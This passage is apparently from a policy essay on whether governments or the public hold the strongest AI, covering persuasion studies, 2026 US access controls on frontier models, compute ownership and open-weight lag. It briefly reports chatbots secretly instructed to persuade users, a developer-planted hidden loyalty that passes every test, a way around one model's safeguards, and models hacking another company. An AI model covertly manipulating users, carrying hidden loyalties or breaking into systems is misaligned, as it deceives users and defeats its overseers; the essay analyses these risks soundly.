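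Bismarck is a less frightening precedent than his name suggests, because he outwitted Austria and France but could not manage the German public. In 1878 he got parliament to ban socialist organisations and newspapers, although socialists could still stand for election. Their vote rose from 437,000 that year to 1.4 million in 1890, when the law lapsed. In diplomacy he had faced a few ministers whose aims he understood, and he could not outmanoeuvre millions of voters in the same way. Even the best adviser can help only a ruler who listens, and the new emperor, Wilhelm II, dismissed Bismarck in 1890 and then let his secret treaty with Russia expire.

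Forethought concedes that AI's advantage over people in strategy and persuasion is uncertain. The advantage should be larger in law and hacking, where a system can check its work against a statute or test it on a computer. A political strategist has to wait months for a result and can't rerun the election.

### Arguing with the public

Persuasion is one political skill that researchers have measured fairly well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for around 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political.

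| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them. Coaching narrowed the gap a little, but no one's estimated score in either experiment exceeded the AI's average.

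The AI won mainly because it wrote more, and faster. It typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This creates an information asymmetry within the conversation, because whoever runs the AI can check its claims beforehand and the listener has no time to.

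In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

A government could afford to argue with everyone this way. At the 2025 price of Claude Haiku 4.5, six replies of that length would cost about a cent. A model ten times as expensive could write them for 50 million voters for about $6 million, not counting the cost of processing the voters' replies. But each voter would have to spend a quarter of an hour on the conversation, which the researchers had paid their participants to do.

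The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had disappeared after four and a half months. A ruler would therefore get the most from persuasion just before a vote, or would have to keep repeating it.

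Hiding the persuasion in a chatbot that people already use for other things could get around their reluctance. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot that the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about the payment.

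The eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could well be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a hidden argument might have been weeks old. But even among people whose chatbot had a chance to raise the subject within the previous day, hidden argument had less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

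The main difficulty was that the secretly instructed chatbot had few openings to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the people using it had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for all participants. By the end, 40 per cent of the chatbot's users still had not encountered it. Those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a real discussion. People with the secretly instructed chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less inclined to go on using it.

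A government that pressed an AI company to slant its chatbot would face the same choice between subtlety and effect. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and was publicly ridiculed. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly. They also say a determined company might do better than they did, because it could train the model to persuade rather than just instruct it, or feed it biased sources, and its users would not know they were in an experiment.

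A ruler who can force people to pay attention has less need to be subtle. In 2019 the Chinese Communist Party launched Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that awards points for reading about Xi Jinping's ideas and taking quizzes on them, and many party members came under pressure to earn points every day. Replacing the quizzes with a chatbot that argues with users would make the app much more like a daily open conversation. Nobody has published a test of that, and people who are forced to talk may simply say what they think is expected of them.

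Amodei thinks future AIs that knew people for years could essentially brainwash many of them, perhaps most. The experiments give this only limited support. Today's AI persuades strangers by giving them many claims quickly, and twelve weeks of familiarity did not make the hidden arguments effective. But a trusted assistant that argued openly for years would combine features that researchers have so far tested only separately.

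Much of this power could belong to the companies that supply the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that when both sides in an election use the same few models, the suppliers can influence the result by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. They could do this even if everyone had equal access to the models.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Someone has to write a chatbot's secret instructions, and that person might tell a journalist. Governments face similar risks in nearly everything they do, because officials and soldiers can refuse an order, leak it or testify about it later. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen. The local authorities decided not to use force, and the East German government fell within months.

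An official's refusal can matter even when somebody else carries out the order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and a third official dismissed the prosecutor. By then the public knew what the president wanted, and the demands for his impeachment grew.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have stayed at least loosely tied to what people want because they depend on people's cooperation. A ruler cannot treat police and soldiers, or the families they come from, too badly, because the police and soldiers might overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Amodei similarly worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could use a drone army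 without anyone else's cooperation.

Leaks depend on numbers too. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any year, whatever the others do. If p is that chance, n is the number of people who know and t is the number of years, the secret survives with a probability of

(1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

A secret shared by 1,000 insiders has a less than 1 per cent chance of lasting five years, compared with 95 per cent for one shared by ten. The NSA has already followed this logic. Two months after Edward Snowden, a former system administrator, began his disclosures, the agency's director announced plans to cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 per cent and automate much of their work.

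The formula overstates the risk that a large staff will leak when the staff believe in their work. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and they largely kept its secret for about thirty years. People seem much more likely to reveal what troubles them. Automation would therefore do more to protect secrets that officials find shameful than those they find merely important, and the public has the most reason to want to know the shameful ones.

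Governments also need citizens' money. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a future state living off AI profits with "rentier states", which live off oil and similar income. When a government does not need to tax its people, it has less reason to educate them or listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. The history of statistics partly supports this. Necker published France's accounts because he needed lenders to trust the Crown, and a ministry with its own income from AI might not bother. That would be a large change from today, when workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, so a government that wants revenue has to care whether people have jobs.

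AI could widen the gap without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival countries do, because it saves money, and because AI officials would not take bribes or build a following of their own. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Citizens might then need AI to understand the rules they lived under, as the homeowner in Chicago already needs a statistician to understand her tax bill.

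Oil is an imperfect comparison, though. Norway has earned enormous sums from it since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most open democracies. It had strong institutions before the oil arrived, which suggests that new revenue matters less where citizens can already hold their government to account. Most democracies also already have elections, courts and newspapers, so the argument is more worrying for countries where these are weak.

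Human officials do not always protect the public. Ordinary civil servants have carried out terrible orders in many countries, and Egypt's scribes used their discretion to cheat both the pharaoh and the peasants. An AI official might treat people more fairly. It could also keep a full record of every order it received, whereas a minister can give a human aide an illegal instruction in private and leave no record. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law, refuse to help with coups and alert independent people when somebody asks for such help. If developers succeeded, AI could replace some of the resistance that human insiders now provide. But the people who buy and configure a government's AI may be the ones it ought to report, and they could choose a model that was not trained this way.

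Rulers who replaced their officials with AI would also take a risk. Weber's king could set his experts against one another, but a ruler who relied on one AI system would have to trust whoever trained it. Forethought warns that a developer could make a system secretly loyal to the developer. Such a system would pass every test and serve the government well until the developer asked it to do something else. An outside audit might catch this, unless the developer was so far ahead that nobody else understood its methods. The ruler would then know little more than the public about the system that had replaced the officials.

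## Who has the strongest AI now: the state, the companies or the public?

A ruler who wants millions of AI workers, or advice that nobody else can get, first has to obtain the AI. At the end of 2026, the strongest models belong to a few American companies, whose own staff use each new model first. The companies then offer some models only to selected partners and sell most of the rest to the public. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

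| Access | Example in late 2026 | Who can use it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | The Claude model that wrote the lattice papers | Company staff, and sometimes government testers | The company |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | The company or the US government |
| Public sale | Claude Fable 5.2 | Almost anyone who pays | The company or the US government |
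| Open-weight | Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody |

The partners' advantage over the public is narrow. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6. A citizen who wants to study the budget or draft a tax appeal can therefore buy much the same capability as a partner, but she has to pass Anthropic's vetting first if she wants to look for security flaws in her town's computer systems.

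The companies' lead over their customers is harder to measure, because they rarely publish scores for unreleased models. One new version can make a large difference on hard problems. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on a difficult coding test, compared with 32.4 per cent for Fable 5.1. A company one version ahead of the public may have a lead of about that size.

### From Glasswing to the June order

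Anthropic introduced the partner level on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Mythos was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software also got access. Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and noted that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

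The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, so it had chosen at most about one in a thousand of them for access. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

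The government was already becoming more involved. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

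Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. Developers can work with the government to choose which partners get early access. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing system.

### Nineteen days offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued a mandatory export-control directive to Anthropic, which had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied.

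The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. The company thought applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

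Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw any factual basis for the government's action. But Anthropic had written in a 2 June post that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release of Mythos-level abilities. It released Fable 5 soon afterwards. Officials who had read that post had some reason to be nervous. They may also have had evidence they did not share, which outsiders cannot check.

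A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon and was not very afraid of the model. The timing makes this plausible. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to restrict its new model, so security fears probably played some part.

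On 26 June the government let a limited group, roughly 100 organisations according to Quartz (2026), use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

### Twenty approved customers

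OpenAI had planned to put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 26 June. At the government's request, it offered the model only to customers whose names it had shared with officials. There were roughly 20, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the model as the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not managed a complete attack on its own, and OpenAI thought it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI said it chose a gradual release partly because tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

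OpenAI nevertheless objected to making government control of access the "long-term default". It argued that this would keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because it loses sales while it waits, but Anthropic's estimate of how many defenders need these tools supports it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written an AI bill, objected to officials deciding company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight."

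The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The company began selling the model to the public on 9 July. Sam Altman said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part in the approval, which he called a "collaborative back and forth" (Quartz, 2026). He also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government took one, it would profit from sales of the models it tests.

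The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 hardly matters to a citizen writing an appeal. But if the government can choose the first 20 customers for this model, it can do the same for the next one, and it could ask for a longer delay.

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House had begun to do this more generally. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source told CNBC that companies would need official approval before adding partners to a launch. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) interpreted this as covering the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The administration also launched Gold Eagle in July, a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software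 flaws.

A White House official denied it, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take its main rival's best models offline. Two think tanks that often disagree, the progressive Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, concluded that the voluntary system worked like a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the foundation predicted this when Trump signed the order.

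### Rules that only the companies may read

The executive order called for a framework setting out how the vetting would work. On 4 August officials went through it in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). By then the case for some kind of vetting had grown stronger. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. That case does not depend on keeping the rules secret, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the secrecy "baffling".

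Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework on 7 August and then sued. The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Officials did have to give the plaintiffs a list of the records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld this document under exemptions for classified information, material that another law makes secret, and internal deliberations.

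Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer who knew exactly which hacking tests a model had to face could train it to do well on them. But the request also covered the legal authority for the framework and the names of the trusted partners, and publishing the legal authority would not help anyone cheat. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything like this, but the Democrats would find it hard to discover or challenge if officials never named the partners.

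The testers may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The NSA's role seems larger than the published order suggests. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the testing. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models, so the claim is hard to check, though it fits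 the agency's request for a pause in cryptography research.

### Testing a model is different from using it

If the system works as the order describes, the government gets a model up to 30 days before the partners do, and the public may wait longer. But the companies have it before the government, and the order allows them to restrict how officials use it. An agency that is testing whether a model can break into a power station may not be allowed to use it for analysing foreign politics or drafting laws. Classified agreements might allow broader use, but outsiders would not know.

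VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models properly. The labour department and most courts have nobody who could do this. Early access therefore mostly strengthens one intelligence agency, while most of the government gets new models when the public does, or later.

### Companies own most of the computers

The government would need its own compute to train a frontier model or to run millions of copies without a supplier's help. In 2025 Epoch AI studied 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the total computing power had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent. Governments and universities together owned less than 20 per cent. The largest government machine, El Capitan at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, had about 22 per cent of the AI performance of Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in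 Memphis.

The study covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and it would have missed anything an intelligence agency kept secret. But a government is unlikely to be hiding as much computing capacity as the companies own. Epoch AI later estimated that five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, which leaves less than 30 per cent for China, every smaller company and every government. Even if the US government owned a third of the remainder, which is probably far too high, it would have under 10 per cent of the total.

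In 2019 governments and universities owned most of this computing power, largely because they had bought big machines for science and weapons research. They kept buying them, but companies spent far more once they expected to make money from AI. A government can also rent compute, and in an emergency it could try to take control of some, but it would still need the engineers who know how to use it.

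### Slow customers

Governments have also been slow to use AI that is already on sale. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 across 11 agencies. That growth started from almost nothing, and a single "use" might be a chatbot for a few staff. Officials told the auditors that they struggled to comply with federal rules, find technical staff and money, and keep their own policies up to date.

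Most federal officials waited over two and a half years longer than the public for official access to ChatGPT. Anyone with an internet connection could try it from November 2022, but the federal government's purchasing agency did not arrange a deal for all agencies until August 2025. A few agencies had started earlier, and many officials were no doubt using ChatGPT on their own phones.

Some of this delay protects people. An agency that put tax returns into a chatbot on the day it was released could leak them, and the homeowner in Chicago would not want an untested model to value her house. The government can also move faster when it wants to. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform that offered AI to about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini.

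These arrangements make agencies dependent on their suppliers. Under the 2025 deal, OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year's use of ChatGPT, presumably hoping that officials would find it hard to stop using it and that the company could then raise the price.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can set terms on use as well as price. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

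The surveillance dispute was partly about what the law already allows. In February Amodei pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and could use AI to link each person's records across the whole population. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that. He also argued that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved.

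The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Voters elect a government, not Amodei, to decide how to defend the country. A commander could not rely on software if its maker might object in the middle of an operation.

The Al Habtoor Research Centre explains that after Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. The day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI said its contract ruled out similar uses, although it accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful purposes.

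Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

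The appeals court had much the same worry as Forethought, which warned that a government using AI has to trust whoever trained it. There was no need to suspect Anthropic of building a secret loyalty into Claude, because the company had openly said what it would not allow. The California court was protecting a company's right to state such limits. If the appeals ruling stands, a supplier that wants military contracts will have good reason to keep its objections private.

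Anthropic lost business by refusing, but the Pentagon still had a frontier model because a competitor supplied one almost immediately. A supplier's conditions will stop a government only if every good supplier insists on them. The Pentagon had no comparable model of its own, so it would have had a harder time if all four companies had refused together.

### Governments that have no frontier company

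Most governments are in a weaker position than Washington, because they have neither a leading AI company nor control over one. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but when the American directive arrived on 12 June, British officials lost access to the model at the same time as everyone else in Britain.

In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, the Brookings scholar Cameron Kerry (2026) argues that the order damaged America's plan to sell its AI abroad, since other countries already wanted to depend less on American technology. The secret framework adds to their uncertainty. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments, and nobody outside the process can answer. In these countries, the gap between rulers and citizens may be smaller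 than the gap between both groups and the United States.

### China

China has leading AI companies too, but its government has far greater formal power over what they offer the public. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products can output. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

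For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires a developer to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, on subjects such as overthrowing the political system. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The authorities want people to get answers, provided they are acceptable, so the second rule stops a company from complying by building a chatbot that never discusses politics.

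The rules cover only services for the public. A company or research institute can use an unregistered model internally, and anyone with enough hardware can download open-weight models and run them privately. The restrictions therefore affect ordinary people with a phone most.

The Chinese state still relies on companies for AI models. In early 2025, Futian district in Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's model to help officials with documents and other routine work. Other local governments did much the same within weeks of the model's public release. On this evidence, Chinese officials adopted new AI faster than American ones, although some of these projects may have been mainly for show.

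A Chinese supplier would find it much harder to set conditions as Anthropic did. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company that refused would have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the security services. If those services wanted a company's newest model before its release, they could probably get it.

There is no public evidence that Beijing has a secret model better than those of Chinese companies. Building one would take scarce chips, and Epoch AI's 2025 study estimated China's share of AI supercomputing power at about 15 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the United States. Chinese companies have done well despite this shortage. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the result "concerning".

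## Does the spread of AI to the public keep the gap bounded?

The Kimi K3 result that concerned David Sacks should reassure anyone who fears that a government will keep the best AI for itself. Moonshot published the model's weights, so people in any country could run something close to the best American models, and no official could reverse the release. The diffusion argument generalises from such cases. Rival companies copy one another's advances, researchers publish their methods, prices fall, and someone soon releases a free model about as good as the recent best. A government may get a capability first, but the public gets it soon afterwards, so the government doesn't stay far ahead.

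### Why it might work

Much of the case comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new tool before it helps them much. On that view, a government gains little by getting a model six months early, since it cannot reorganise a ministry in that time. The slow arrival of ChatGPT in American agencies fits this view well.

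They also think extra intelligence is of limited use for some questions. An election depends on so many accidents that trained forecasters may already be about as accurate as anyone can be, and a president with a much better model than a newspaper has might predict the result no better. They predicted that extra intelligence would also be of limited use in persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and his colleagues, in which AI beat professional canvassers, is slight evidence against this. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 suggest that human experts were nowhere near the limit in mathematics, but it seems more plausible that they are near it in politics.

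Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because each would become a single point of failure. They would rather have many defenders with good tools.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration", which means developing technologies that help people protect themselves, such as encryption, secure hardware and vaccines, faster than those that help them attack or control others. This improves on the plain diffusion argument, because a citizen with good defences, such as a phone the state can't break into, doesn't need AI as capable as the state's.

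Buterin suspected that a balance of power between many AIs would be unstable, because he had spent years trying to stop any one group or program from dominating Ethereum.

### Three months behind, or eight

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the access lag in days. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a closed model on public sale had scored as well on an index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. No better one had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

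Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the open-weight Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind.

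Estimates of the lag vary partly because they rely on different tests. On a published exam of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9. On a private test written by CAISI, in which a model rewrites software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. Developers can train a model towards a published exam, and an easy exam can't separate two good models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Most of what a citizen would want to do with AI is not on any published exam, so the three-month estimate is probably too low.

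The lag in hacking ability matters most to governments. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor in October. Kimi K3 did less well than its general reputation suggested, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

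None of these figures measures the gap between a paying customer and the state. She can buy Claude Fable 5.2 the day it goes on sale, so she is behind only the models available exclusively to companies and government testers. The open-weight lag measures how much further behind she would be if the companies or the government withdrew all other models, as happened to Fable 5 for 19 days in the summer. For example, if a company's staff are three months ahead of its customers, and open-weight models are three months behind those customers, people who rely on open weights are six months behind the staff.

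Someone who wants nobody to see her questions has to use a model even further behind the frontier. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people rent them from a company that could log what they ask. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. A dissident running AI on her own computer might therefore be using a model as much as a year behind the frontier.

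### Falling prices

A model is useful to the public only if people can afford it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a full check of a county's tax model costs $1,000 in AI work today, it would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) had earlier estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall each year.

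Competition from open-weight models seems to cause some of the fall in AI prices. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80 per cent, a month after announcing it. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that at the old price Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Two weeks before the cut, Kimi K3 had ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a comparison of text answers while costing 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

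*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall, using 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices roughly halved in a year. The price of a finished task stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens. The faster and slower estimates can both be right, because last year's abilities become very cheap while people who want this year's keep paying about as much as before. Last year's abilities may be enough for an ordinary citizen, but somebody arguing against a government that uses this year's model would have to pay the higher price.

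The easiest part of the diffusion argument to accept is that many people use AI. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, used ChatGPT every week. By contrast, no one outside GCHQ could use public-key encryption when the agency invented it.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months does not show how far ahead the leader is, because that also depends on how much AI improves in those months. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D months and the public reaches each level L months later. The leader has then always had L extra months of growth, which is L/D doublings, and is ahead by a factor of

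2^(L/D).

| Public's lag | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 8 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

If the public lags the leader by six months and capability doubles every four months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable as the public. If capability instead doubles every two months, the same lag makes the leader 8 times as capable. An official could still truthfully say that the public was six months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the frontier, a shorter lag than that of earlier open-weight models, but added that "the months are denser now".

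The same formula can be used to compare AI with the older cases. Suppose, for illustration, that knowledge of cryptography doubled every 20 years in the 1970s and 1980s. IBM's 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis would then have put it ahead by a factor of 2^(16/20), or 1.74. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the same ratio for closed and open AI models, based on a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months. A few months' lead in AI may therefore be as large an advantage as many years of NSA secrecy were in cryptography.

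For the factor to stay constant, the lag would have to shrink as fast as the doubling time. Part of the lag might, since a developer who uses AI to write code can catch up with a rival sooner. But a school board still meets once a month, and a hospital has to test a new system before using it on patients. If AI progress accelerates, these slow human steps will make up a growing share of the lag.

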